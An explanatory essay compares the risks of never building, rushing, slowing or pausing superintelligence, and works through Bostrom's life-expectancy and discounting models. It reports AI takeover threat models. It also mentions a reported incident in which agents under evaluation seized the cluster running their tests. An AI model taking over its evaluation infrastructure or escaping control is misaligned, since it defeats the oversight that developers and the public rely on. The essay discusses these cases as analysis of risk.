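# Weighing existential risk against individual risk when choosing how to develop AI

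## What are the options, and what risks come with each?

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is the nearer milestone, AI at about human level in all areas. Nobody has built superintelligence yet, but several companies are trying to. Some people close to the work think it could cure most diseases, some think it could kill everyone, and quite a few think it could do either.

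The decision whether and when to build advanced AI affects two kinds of risk. *Existential risk* is the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its potential. A plague that killed everyone would qualify, and so would a permanent world dictatorship. *Individual risk* is each living person's risk of dying or suffering from ordinary causes. One example is a 70-year-old's chance of a fatal heart attack in the next ten years.

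The four broad options are to never build superintelligence, to build it as soon as possible, to slow its development, or to reach the capability and pause before wide deployment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits" or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast "is reckless". Delay brings losses like the death of his father, from a disease that became curable a few years later.

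### Never building it

If nobody ever builds superintelligence, people will keep dying of the same things they die of now. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). That is about 62 million a year.

The *mortality hazard* is a person's chance of dying in a given year. For a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, it is between 0.05% and 0.08%. Worldwide it is roughly 0.76%, based on 62 million deaths a year in a population of about 8.2 billion. Bostrom's models use 2.5%, more than three times the current death rate, because a constant hazard of 1 in 40 gives an average of 40 more years of life. The worldwide rate and Bostrom's figure can both be right, since most people alive are fairly young and their hazard will rise as they age. But a constant hazard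 puts too many deaths in the early years and too few in the later ones, which matters for any question about short delays.

Other threats to everyone, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, also remain. These are *state risks*, which accumulate for as long as a situation lasts. For example, living on a flood plain for twenty years brings roughly twice the exposure of living there for ten. Bostrom expects the background level of existential risk to rise as powerful technologies other than AI arrive, but he gives no probability for pandemics or nuclear war.

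Hardly anyone argues that superintelligence should never be built. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, call for a global ban on advanced AI and the computing infrastructure behind it. Their proposed treaty would have no end date, but Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. He worries that strict worldwide enforcement could lead towards totalitarianism, or that the ban could become permanent. If humanity needs superintelligence to achieve most of its potential, a permanent ban would itself be an existential catastrophe, even though it would kill nobody directly.

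### Building it as soon as possible

The main new danger here is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue ends nobody intended and people cannot stop them. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, discussed it in lectures in November 2026. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) says the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes for better, but thinks the risk stays exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. He also thinks a swarm of AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027.

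The *catastrophe probability* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone or, more generally, the expected share of people it kills. For example, if there is a 10% chance that everyone dies and a further 20% chance that half of humanity dies, the catastrophe probability is 20%. It can differ from the coin-flip chance of a takeover, because a takeover might not kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think doom is almost certain. Bostrom gives no estimate and runs his models with values from 1% to 99%, but he thinks it is far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose aims conflict with people's, would kill everyone.

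Much of this danger is a *transition risk*, which people face once, when they move to a new situation. The size of the risk depends on conditions at the time of the transition, not on how long people waited beforehand. Bostrom models the launch of superintelligence as a single transition, but acknowledges in a footnote that superintelligence may instead spread gradually through the economy, with no launch day.

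People can also do great harm with AI that stays entirely under their control. Amodei lists cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) includes highly destructive technologies and mechanisms that concentrate power or lock in one set of values among the challenges of a very fast transition. Concentrated power and locked-in values could leave everybody alive, but they would still be existential catastrophes if they permanently destroyed most of humanity's potential. Estimates of the probability of catastrophe that are based only on deaths leave out these outcomes.

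People would also keep dying of ordinary causes after launch. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, which would still leave years of deaths at roughly the present rate. Bostrom's models omit this lag because they assume that mortality falls as soon as a launch succeeds.

This path has political backing. Donald Trump rejected Amodei's proposal for a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

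### Slowing its development

Slowing down can mean a delay of anywhere from two weeks to decades. At the short end, Anthropic has promised that after training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants developers to stop, dismisses this offer as wholly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei hopes for a longer delay of "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, as quoted in The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

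Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asks for much more. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is nowhere near that long, so he thinks the slowdown probably needs an international deal. One such deal, "Plan A" in the AI 2040 scenario, would delay superintelligence until 2040. *FP! Week In Review #41* (2026), from the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes it with open disbelief, mainly at the economic growth the scenario assumes.

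All these delays are meant to lower the catastrophe probability before launch. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the odds depend on how carefully developers train and test their systems, and on whether they hold one back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed like those of "grim cosmic dice". The *rate of safety progress* is the fraction by which a year of safety work lowers the catastrophe probability. At 10% a year, a catastrophe probability of 50% falls to 45% after one year.

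State risks continue during a delay. About 62 million people die of ordinary causes each year, but only the deaths that a successful launch would have prevented count against delaying. People also remain exposed to misuse of existing AI. Bostrom mentions that a slowdown could create further risks if work moves to less scrupulous developers, or if computing power builds up during a pause and makes progress explosive when it ends.

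### Reaching the capability, then pausing

On the fourth path, developers keep going until they have an AGI-level system, then hold it back from wide use while they test and repair it. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest during this pause, because researchers can study the real system under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help make it safe. He has in mind pauses of months or a few years, so fewer people would die of ordinary causes during them than during a slowdown of decades.

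The pause protects people only against dangers that come with deployment. A finished system is a target for theft even before it is deployed, and a system can do harm while developers are still testing it. In the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, agents that OpenAI was testing took over the cluster that ran their evaluation. Christiano thinks the episode followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not aim to take over completely.

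Bostrom adds that the world may become more dangerous at about this time, since near-AGI systems could spread the means to make bioweapons or raise the geopolitical stakes enough to start a major war. A developer that pauses alone can also do so only until a competitor catches up, and he estimates that current leads are a few months.

The table gathers the main risks. Its last column names the paths on which each one weighs most.

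| Risk | Likelihood | Timing | Whom it strikes | Where it weighs most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, ageing, accidents | Certain: about 170,000 deaths a day | Continuous, until medicine changes | Everyone in the end, the old and sick first | Never building; long slowdowns |
| Engineered pandemics, nuclear war | Uncertain; Bostrom gives no figure | Any year; exposure grows with time | Possibly everyone, and all later generations | Never building; long slowdowns |
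| Loss of control of AI | Disputed; Christiano puts takeover near 50% if people build as fast as they can | Around launch, possibly during testing | Possibly everyone at once, and all later generations | Building as soon as possible |
| Misuse of AI | No agreed figure | Already under way; grows with capability | The attackers' targets; with bioweapons, possibly everyone | Building as soon as possible |
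| A ban that becomes permanent or oppressive | No agreed figure | Years after the ban starts | People then alive, and later generations | Never building; enforced slowdowns |

### Putting the risks on one scale

Comparing a steady toll of deaths with an uncertain sudden disaster requires a common measure. The usual one is *expected value*, calculated by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. An operation with a 90% chance of 50 more years of life and a 10% chance of immediate death has an expected value of 45 years.

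Health economists measure benefits in *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs, weighting each year of life by its quality. Two years that a patient rates half as good as healthy ones make one QALY. A *discount rate* is the yearly percentage by which later benefits count for less than earlier ones; at 3%, a year of life 24 years from now counts for about half as much as a year now. Bostrom's discount rate reflects only a preference for having benefits sooner, because his models already include the chance of dying before they arrive.

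There is also *diminishing marginal utility*, which means each further unit of a good adds less value than the one before. Most people would rather add ten years to a life of 30 years than to one of 1,390.

### Whose lives go into the sum

On the *person-affecting view*, the only interests that count are those of people who exist, or will exist whatever anyone chooses. Unless medicine changes radically, nearly all of the 8.2 billion people now alive will be dead in a hundred years. An AI catastrophe would take away their remaining decades, but if superintelligence is never built, they will lose whatever extra life it could have brought. Individual deaths matter so much on this view because, like extinction, they affect everyone whose interests count.

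The *impersonal view* also counts the lives of all possible future people, including those who will exist only if a certain choice is made. When individuals die of ordinary causes, others take their place and humanity continues. Extinction would prevent every later generation from existing, and if there could be very many of them, that loss outweighs everything else in the calculation.

Suppose that delaying AI by a year lowers the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. In expectation, that saves 8.2 million of the people now alive, but as many as 62 million die of ordinary causes during the year. The delay looks bad if we count only present lives. Now suppose that a trillion people would live in the future if humanity survives. The same reduction in risk then saves a billion lives in expectation, and the delay looks very good. The tenth of a point and the trillion people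 are made up for this example, but the disagreement does not depend on their exact size.

### A working paper on timing

Bostrom's paper is the fullest attempt to do this weighing with explicit models. He asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people who are already alive, and compares the decision to a patient's choice about risky surgery. He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching, then adds safety progress, discounting, quality of life, risk aversion and safety tests. He adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal view, whichBrings in future generations, for later work. He also sets aside "arcane" considerations, such as the hypothesis that people live in a computer simulation, the moral status of digital minds, and infinite ethics, which he regards as relevant and important but harder to handle. He writes that the analysis does not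 on its own support any particular policy. For readers who still want practical advice, he suggests moving quickly to AGI capability and being ready to slow down before deployment.

He is more guarded in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* than in the PDF. The forum version opens with advice not to fixate on the specific numbers and a warning that the impersonal analysis might never get done. In the PDF, he calls it "clear" that people now alive can expect to live longer if superintelligence comes reasonably soon; in the forum version, he calls it "plausible". In a reply on LessWrong, he said he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or that it is the one he endorses all things considered.

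Some prominent readers still took the paper as advocacy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised its message in his newsletter as "we should go for it", with a pause perhaps making sense at the very end (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*). Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, classes it as AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Both readings fit Bostrom's advice to move quickly better than they fit the disclaimer just before it.

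## Is there an option without risk?

Bostrom argues that refusing to build superintelligence, which looks like the cautious choice, isn't safe either. If it were safe, and launching superintelligence had a 1-in-10 chance of killing everyone, the decision would be easy. Häggström, who abhors Bostrom's conclusion, agrees that one should consider the pros and cons of any action.

### Why not building it is risky too

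Bostrom starts from the fact that people die whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

Some threats could also kill everyone at once without superintelligence. Some of the best examples come from people who want AI development to slow down. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) retell a near miss from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. US warships were dropping depth charges near a Soviet submarine whose crew had lost radio contact and did not know whether a world war had begun. The captain and the political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it. Hendrycks and his co-authors attribute humanity's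 survival of the nuclear age to luck rather than wisdom.

They are just as worried about engineered pandemics. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people already have the skills and access to create new pathogens. The price of gene synthesis, which produces custom DNA, halves about every 15 months. If that continued for ten years, it would fall to 1/256 of today's price. They also expect AI assistants to multiply the number of people who could create such pathogens. Stopping short of superintelligence would not remove that danger, because the assistants would still exist.

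Not building superintelligence is therefore risky too, and we have to compare it with the other options. If war and pandemics had a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year (a made-up figure), the chance over a century would be about 9.5%, close to the 1-in-10 chance that seemed irresponsible.

These background threats are a reason to build superintelligence only to the extent that it would reduce them. Bostrom thinks it could help countries avoid war and counter new bioweapons. If it did neither, people would face the same threats whether or not it was built.

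Bostrom's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares also has a problem, because it uses "everyone dies" in a different sense than they do. They mean that all people die together and nobody comes after them, whereas he means that each person dies in turn, as people always have, while others are born. Both claims can be true, but they describe very different losses.

### Roulette and surgery

In their 2023 article *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, the policy lawyer Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy say they think even a "safer" superintelligence would amount to playing Russian roulette with "a live round in almost every chamber", instead of the usual one round in six chambers. They want a pause, and they see no hurry to develop superintelligence.

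Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, uses the same comparison differently, to criticize companies and governments. In April 2024 he objected to companies playing Russian roulette "with the entire human race for private gain", according to *Moving AI governance from principles to practice*, a news report from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* that Russell used it again in February 2026 to criticize governments, calling it "a total dereliction of duty" to let private companies do this.

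Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. He thinks the comparison to Russian roulette is misplaced because a roulette player is healthy and can put the gun down. Without bypass surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but rising daily risk of death. Surgery carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but if it works, the patient gains many years in better health. The right choice depends on how much risk the patient can tolerate, how much better life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available.

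Russian roulette would be like surgery if the player had a fatal disease and surviving the shot cured it. Bostrom is therefore disputing what happens to people who don't play and what they gain if they play and survive. This is a good answer to Hunt and Yampolskiy's remark that there is no hurry, since an 85-year-old has good reason to hurry. It is a weaker answer to Russell, whose main complaint is that private companies are taking this risk with other people's lives. A surgeon who operated on strangers for profit without their consent would be doing wrong even if the odds were good.

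### How well does the surgery comparison fit?

Bostrom's analogy of the heart patient fits best for people who are old or seriously ill. The patient has months left, while in Bostrom's models the average living person has 40 years. Someone with a disease that will kill them in 40 years would probably not have a dangerous operation this week, because they could wait for surgeons to improve. This is why Bostrom goes on to ask how long a delay is worthwhile.

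The comparison also makes the risk sound better understood than it is. A heart surgeon can tell a patient how many people died in earlier operations of the same kind. Nobody has launched a superintelligence before, so estimates of the probability of catastrophe rest on judgement. The first human heart transplant, in 1967, would be a better match. The patient, Louis Washkansky, lived for 18 days. Surgeons learned from his case and others like it, and many later patients lived for years, but a launch that killed everyone would leave nobody to benefit from its lessons.

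In ITU's *AI Governance Day*, Russell points out that medicines must go through extensive clinical trials before companies can sell them. Early trials involve only a few volunteers, so a bad drug harms only a few people. The nearest equivalent for AI is a pause for testing before deployment. Bostrom includes such tests in one of his models, but assumes they usually couldn't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

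A successful launch may also help patients more slowly than a successful operation. Bostrom imagines doctors regrowing lost neurons in people with Alzheimer's disease and eliminating every tumour cell without the side effects of chemotherapy. Superintelligence might discover both treatments, but hospitals would still have to deliver them. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on AI risk, said at the 2024 ITU roundtable that healthcare needs many changes unrelated to AI development, including better data and regulatory reform.

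The biggest difference is that each person is dying but humanity is not. When a patient dies in surgery, other people go on living and having children, but the worst outcome of an AI launch would leave nobody alive to do so.

Imagine a village where a hereditary disease kills everyone by the age of 80. Children keep being born, and the village has lasted for a thousand years. A doctor offers a treatment that would let people live for centuries. Everyone, including the children, must take it on the same day, and there is a one-in-five chance that it kills them all. To a villager of 79, this looks like Bostrom's surgery. To someone who cares mostly about whether there will still be a village, it looks a lot more like roulette, though with a large prize. (Whether the doctor may treat villagers who refuse is a separate question.)

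So the surgery comparison depends on the person-affecting view. Bostrom adopts that view openly, but his abstract opens with the unqualified comparison and introduces the view only in the next sentence. His conclusion again calls surgery the "appropriate analogy", which it is for his question of what is best for people now alive. Hunt and Yampolskiy ask a different question, citing the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that we should consider humanity's whole future, which could last billions of years. On that timescale, a delay of a few decades is short enough that there is no hurry.

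### What if catastrophe is nearly certain?

Yudkowsky and Soares reach the opposite conclusion from Bostrom mainly because they disagree with him about the odds. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that superhuman AI would kill us all if people build it with anything like modern methods and the current understanding of AI. According to Bostrom, Soares and Yudkowsky regard creating it as far worse than sentencing all of humanity to death. Bostrom adds in a footnote that people sentenced to death in the United States survive for about 22 years on average, and that only 16% of the sentences end in execution.

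If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that superintelligence built soon would almost certainly kill everyone, building it soon is a terrible idea. Deaths from ordinary causes would hardly matter to the decision, because there would be almost no chance of the superintelligence preventing them. But this is still a comparison between two risky options, and it favors not building because they put the probability of extinction so high.

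To show that the comparison itself is a mistake, they would have to show that a launch has no chance of going well, however long people wait, so that there is no benefit to weigh. They don't seem to believe that, since Bostrom notes that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered "supergeniuses" to help with the transition to superintelligence. So they need to defend their estimate for the near future and their hope that a long delay would improve it.

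Hunt and Yampolskiy come closer to claiming that there is no chance at all, because they argue that nobody can ever control an AI that improves itself. They say control requires people to explain the system's choices, predict them, and check that the explanations and predictions are right. People can't explain how today's systems reach their decisions, and they would have to be about as intelligent as a superintelligence to predict what it will do. If they can't explain or predict its choices, they have nothing reliable to check.

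If this is right, safety research can't make superintelligence controllable, and there is no point in delaying development until it does. But it doesn't follow that superintelligence would almost certainly kill us. Hunt and Yampolskiy also write that we have "no way of knowing" what a superintelligence's activities would mean for human survival, which is a reason for uncertainty. They argue that loss of control would lead to death because stronger beings have generally crushed or subjugated weaker ones. That is a reason to worry, but they would need to show that it applies to a system whose aims people have at least tried to shape.

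They also think companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them. This is a sensible rule about who has to produce the evidence, but it doesn't make holding the systems back safe. Drug regulators put the burden of proof on companies too, and they still approve chemotherapy drugs with severe side effects because untreated cancer is often worse.

### What if the risk must first be negligible?

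Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI risk differs from the side effects of a new drug because it is global and extinction is permanent. In their view, the benefits of AI could justify the risks only if the risks were negligible. They suggest developing AI slowly until the existential risk is, for example, below 0.001% per century.

That is a very demanding standard. A 0.001% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people now alive means 82,000 expected deaths, which is roughly how many people die of ordinary causes in 12 hours. Suppose that developers have reduced the risk to 0.002%, and that a launch would immediately prevent most ordinary deaths. If only people now alive count, waiting even one more day to halve the risk would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

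Hendrycks and his co-authors, however, also count future people. They consider the argument that humanity loses access to another galaxy with every year of delay, and reply that it could lose the whole cosmos if it goes extinct. With that much at stake, a very low threshold makes sense. But they are also weighing one path against another, because they compare the loss from delay with the loss from extinction and judge extinction far worse.

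Their stronger claim is that certain risks shouldn't be traded against benefits at all. One defense of this is that preventing extinction always comes first, whatever the benefits. But not building superintelligence may also carry an extinction risk above 0.001% per century. Their own account of the Cuban Missile Crisis makes it hard to believe that the risk from nuclear war alone is below that threshold. Someone who puts preventing extinction first would still have to work out which path has the lowest total extinction risk. That means comparing paths as Bostrom does, but ignoring ordinary deaths or using them only to break ties.

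Another defence is that creating a new danger is morally worse than leaving an old one in place. Most of us would think it worse for a company to poison a river than to fail to clean up one that was already poisoned. If Hendrycks and his co-authors could show that this difference is large enough, equal risks on two paths would not be equally acceptable, and Bostrom's totals would leave out something important. They don't make this argument in their answer about benefits and risks. Saying that the risk is global isn't enough, since a vaccine given to billions of people also has global risks. With a vaccine, a few people suffer side effects and the rest are fine, whereas an AI catastrophe might kill everyone together, but they would need a separate argument to show that this makes the deaths worse.

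### Are there safer ways to save lives?

A cardiologist can normally offer a patient options between bypass surgery and no treatment, such as drugs, or stents that hold a narrowed artery open. The equivalent options here are specialised medical AI and ordinary research on ageing. Hunt and Yampolskiy said in 2023 that they would support OpenAI if it stopped building more powerful language models and worked on making limited systems safe. In a 2026 podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Yampolskiy urged a switch to narrow AI, systems built for particular tasks.

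Bostrom's first models assume that death rates never improve without superintelligence. He later considers a medical breakthrough from specialised AI or from research that doesn't use AI, and accepts that good anti-ageing therapies could make a much longer delay worthwhile. But he doubts that death rates would fall quickly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach people around the world.

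This is a fair point, but it also applies to treatments that superintelligence invents. His models include no such lag after a launch, so the slowness of medicine counts only against specialised AI. To justify the difference, he would need to argue that superintelligence could make trials and distribution much faster.

Specialised AI has already helped produce drugs that work in people, at least in early trials. One is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that often kills within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. Zuojun Xu and colleagues reported the results of a trial with 71 patients in Nature Medicine in June 2025. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than before, while patients on a placebo could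 breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but only 18 people took that dose, and the trial mainly tested safety. It was too short and small to show whether the drug helps people live longer.

Zasocitinib, which chemists found with the help of computer simulation, has got further. In December 2025, the drug company Takeda announced that zasocitinib had succeeded in two phase 3 trials, the large trials that usually come last before approval. However, it treats psoriasis, a skin disease that rarely kills anyone directly. Other projects have failed. In May 2025, Recursion dropped REC-994, a treatment it had found with AI for a disease of blood vessels in the brain, after longer-term results did not confirm the early signs of benefit.

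Curing diseases one at a time would also add fewer years than one might expect, because someone saved from one disease of old age soon becomes likely to die of another. Jay Olshansky and colleagues estimated in 1990 that eliminating cancer would add only about three years to US life expectancy. Medicine would have to slow or reverse ageing itself to come anywhere near the benefits Bostrom hopes for.

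Research on that is at a much earlier stage. One approach, partial reprogramming, briefly switches on genes that can return adult cells to a younger state. In January 2026, the company Life Biosciences announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared its therapy ER-100 for a first trial in people. The participants have glaucoma or another disease of the optic nerve, and the trial mainly tests safety. Even if ER-100 restored their sight, that wouldn't show that doctors can make a whole body younger. Results for existing drugs are modest so far. In the PEARL trial, published in 2025, healthy older adults spent 48 weeks taking low doses of rapamycin, which extends the lives of mice. The trial's main measure, fat around the organs, did not change significantly.

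Specialised medicine has not yet shown that it can replace what superintelligence might offer, but it can affect the choice even if it offers less. Suppose a patient has 10 years left, and an operation would give them 30 years but has a 20% chance of killing them immediately. The operation gives them an expected 24 years, a gain of 14. If a new pill would safely give the patient 18 years, the operation's expected advantage falls to 6 years. A patient who dislikes risk might well take the pill and wait to see whether the operation gets safer.

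But specialised AI has its own dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design AI system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX. Medical AI would also do little to prevent nuclear war. Governments that chose this path would still have to stop companies from building more general systems, so they would face many of the same enforcement problems as with a ban.

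## How does the simplest comparison of life expectancies work?

In Bostrom's first model, people either launch superintelligence now or never launch it, with no middle course. If they never launch it, the average person lives another 40 years. If they launch it, everyone dies at once with probability x, and otherwise the average person lives another 1,400 years.

A launch therefore gives people an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, and it raises life expectancy if

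(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 shows that x must be below 97.1%. At a catastrophe probability of 90%, for example, the average is still 140 years, three and a half times what people have without a launch.

### Where the 40 and the 1,400 come from

Global life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 years, and the median age of the world's population is a little over 30. Bostrom subtracts the median age from the life expectancy and rounds the result to 40. This shortcut probably underestimates the average remaining years somewhat, because the 73 years include children who die young, and someone who has already reached 30 can expect to live past 73. But using 50 years instead of 40 hardly changes the limit, which becomes 96.4%.

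The life expectancy of 1,400 years is based on the yearly risk of death for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. Bostrom assumes that rejuvenation medicine would keep everyone's risk at about that level, 0.07% a year, for as long as they live. If the risk never changes, life expectancy in years is 1 divided by the yearly risk, just as someone rolling a six-sided die waits an average of six rolls for a six. Dividing 1 by 0.0007 gives a little over 1,400.

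The 1,400 years is an average. If the risk of dying stayed constant, half of people would die within about 970 years, and 5% would live for more than 4,200.

Bostrom calls the figure conservative, since superintelligence could also prevent accidents, infections and suicides, and might let people upload their minds to computers and keep backup copies. People who get the medicine might therefore live even longer, but this doesn't make it more likely that the medicine works or that everyone gets it. When a reader complained that he could just as well have chosen a million or a billion years, Bostrom agreed that he had picked 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily". He wanted to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high, because he had seen opponents of AI claim or insinuate the opposite.

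### The general formula

The same comparison works with other numbers. Let m0 be the mortality hazard without superintelligence and m1 the hazard after a successful launch, so that people can expect 1/m0 more years without it and 1/m1 with it. Let q0 and q1 be the quality weights of a year of life before and after. People then have q0/m0 quality-adjusted years if nobody launches, and an expected (1 − x) × q1/m1 if somebody does. Launching is better if

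x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

With hazards of 1/40 and 1/1,400 and equal quality of life, the fraction is 1/35, so the limit is again 97.1%. If life after the launch is twice as good, the fraction halves and the limit rises to 98.6%.

Bostrom also considers a much smaller benefit, in which remaining life expectancy rises only from 40 years to 60, perhaps because superintelligence fails to stop ageing. The table gives his limits for both cases.

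| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Quality of life has little effect on the acceptable risk when people gain more than a thousand years, but a large effect when they gain 20. For example, if a launch gave people 60 more years instead of 40, and those 60 years were ten times as good, they would count as 600, and the launch would be worth a 93% risk of death.

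The meaning of "ten times as good" isn't obvious. On health economists' usual scale, a year in full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0. If people's lives today average 0.8, perfect health can make them only 1.25 times as good, and the limit in the 60-year case is about 47%. A ratio of 10 makes sense for someone whose life is barely worth living now, but for the average person it requires pleasures or abilities far beyond good health.

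Both weights also have to be positive, so the formula cannot represent a future worse than death. Another reader of Bostrom's post thought such a future quite likely, because powerful people might use AI to keep everyone else in servitude forever. Suppose there is a probability y that people live for 1,400 years in conditions as bad as ordinary life is good. Each of those years cancels out a good one, so the condition becomes x + 2y < 97.1%. A 49% chance of this outcome would make launching worse than never launching, even with no risk of extinction.

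### What drives the 97%

The limit is so high because 1,400 years is 35 times 40. Even if a launch only doubled people's remaining years to 80, the limit would be 50%, and with 400 years it would be 90%. Going from 1,400 years to a million adds less than three percentage points. The limit therefore depends little on how long people live after a successful launch, as long as it's at least a few centuries.

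The limit is more sensitive to how many people benefit. One reader asked what would happen if only 3,000 billionaires got the extra years. The world average would rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and the limit would be about 0.001%. If 1% of people got the treatment, the limit would be 25%, and if 10% did, it would be 77%. The other 90% would then face a 77% risk of death and gain nothing. The 25% and 77% limits also apply if everyone would get the treatment but there is only a 1% or 10% chance that superintelligence can provide it.

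Most of the benefit is also very far away, since about 93% of the expected 1,400 years lie more than a century after the launch. For people to get those years, their risk of dying has to stay low through wars, political upheavals and technologies nobody has thought of yet. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that something other than AI kills everyone, whether or not anyone launches superintelligence. That would reduce the 1,400 years to 583, but 40 years only to 38.5. The limit would still be 93%, so a fairly dangerous future changes the model's result only a little. The result changes much more if people care less about the distant future.

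### Discounting later years

At a discount rate of 3% a year, the limit falls from 97% to about 44%. Discounting has the same effect in the formula as an additional mortality hazard, so we add 0.03 to both hazards:

x < 1 − (m1 + 0.03) / (m0 + 0.03)

The 40 years then count as 18.2 and the 1,400 years as 32.6, so the longer span is worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, rather than 35 times as much. Even living forever would count as only 33.3 years, and the limit would be 45%.

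Bostrom also uses rates of 1.5% and 5%, which give limits of 61% and 32%. He doesn't print these limits, but they fit his results for a world in which safety research makes no progress. At a rate of 3%, for instance, he finds that people should launch immediately if the risk is 20% and never launch if it is 50%.

At a 3% annual discount rate, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today, although the person living it would enjoy it just as much. Discounting seems like a mistake to people who think a good year is equally valuable whenever it comes. But many people would care more about surviving the next decade than about a decade in the year 3000, and Bostrom is trying to judge what is good for people partly by their own preferences. Someone with no such preference can ignore this check and return to the 97% figure.

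Discounting also makes some of the model's simplifications matter more. The constant hazard puts too many deaths in the early years, which now count most. If everyone instead lived for exactly 40 more years, those years would count as 23.3 rather than 18.2, and the limit would be 28%. The real pattern of deaths is somewhere between these two. The medicine might also take time to arrive. If mortality stayed at its old level for ten years after a successful launch, the limit in Bostrom's version would fall from 44% to 31%. Without discounting, the same delay would lower it by less than one percentage point.

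### When each extra year is worth less

So far, a life of 1,400 years has counted as exactly 35 times as valuable as one of 40. Bostrom doubts that most people value extra years this way. He thinks few of us would accept a coin flip that either doubles our remaining lifespan or kills us immediately.

To allow for this, he uses a standard utility function, a formula that turns years into value:

u(years) = years^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

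The curvature γ (gamma) measures how quickly additional years lose value. At zero, every year counts equally. Bostrom mainly uses 0.26, which means raising the number of years to the power 0.74. He bases this on health economics studies that typically find powers between 0.65 and 0.85. With 0.74, a life of 1,400 years is worth about 14 times as much as one of 40, and the limit without discounting is 93%. Across the range found in the studies, the limit stays between 90% and 95%.

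If we discount at 3% first and then raise the result to the power of 0.74, the limit falls to about 35%. The next table also varies the quality of life. These limits follow from Bostrom's formulas, though he doesn't give them himself.

| Assumptions | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years, 3% discounting | 44% | 72% | 94% |
| 1,400 years, power 0.74 | 93% | 96% | 99% |
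| 1,400 years, both | 35% | 61% | 88% |
| 60 years, both | 11% | 47% | 84% |

When Bostrom introduces diminishing value, he combines it with 3% discounting and a life that is twice as good, so his assumptions give a limit of 61% on acceptable risk. That is still very high, but more than a third of it depends on the better quality of life. Someone who expects only 20 extra years of ordinary quality should refuse any risk above 11%.

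A power of 0.74 may also be too bold for many people. Someone with that power would reject Bostrom's coin flip, but only just, since they would accept up to a 40% risk of immediate death to double their remaining lifespan. Someone who would take that gamble only if the risk were 10% or less has a power of about 0.15, and their limit for gaining 1,400 years is 42%, even with no discounting. Readers can estimate their own limit from the risk they would accept to double their remaining lifespan, although nobody has lived for centuries and we may be poor at guessing how much we would value the thousandth year.

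At a curvature of 1 or more, the function assigns a value of minus infinity to having zero years left, so even a one-in-a-billion risk of immediate death outweighs any finite gain in years. No sensible person chooses this way, so the function is unsuitable for people this cautious, at least when it counts only the years they have left.

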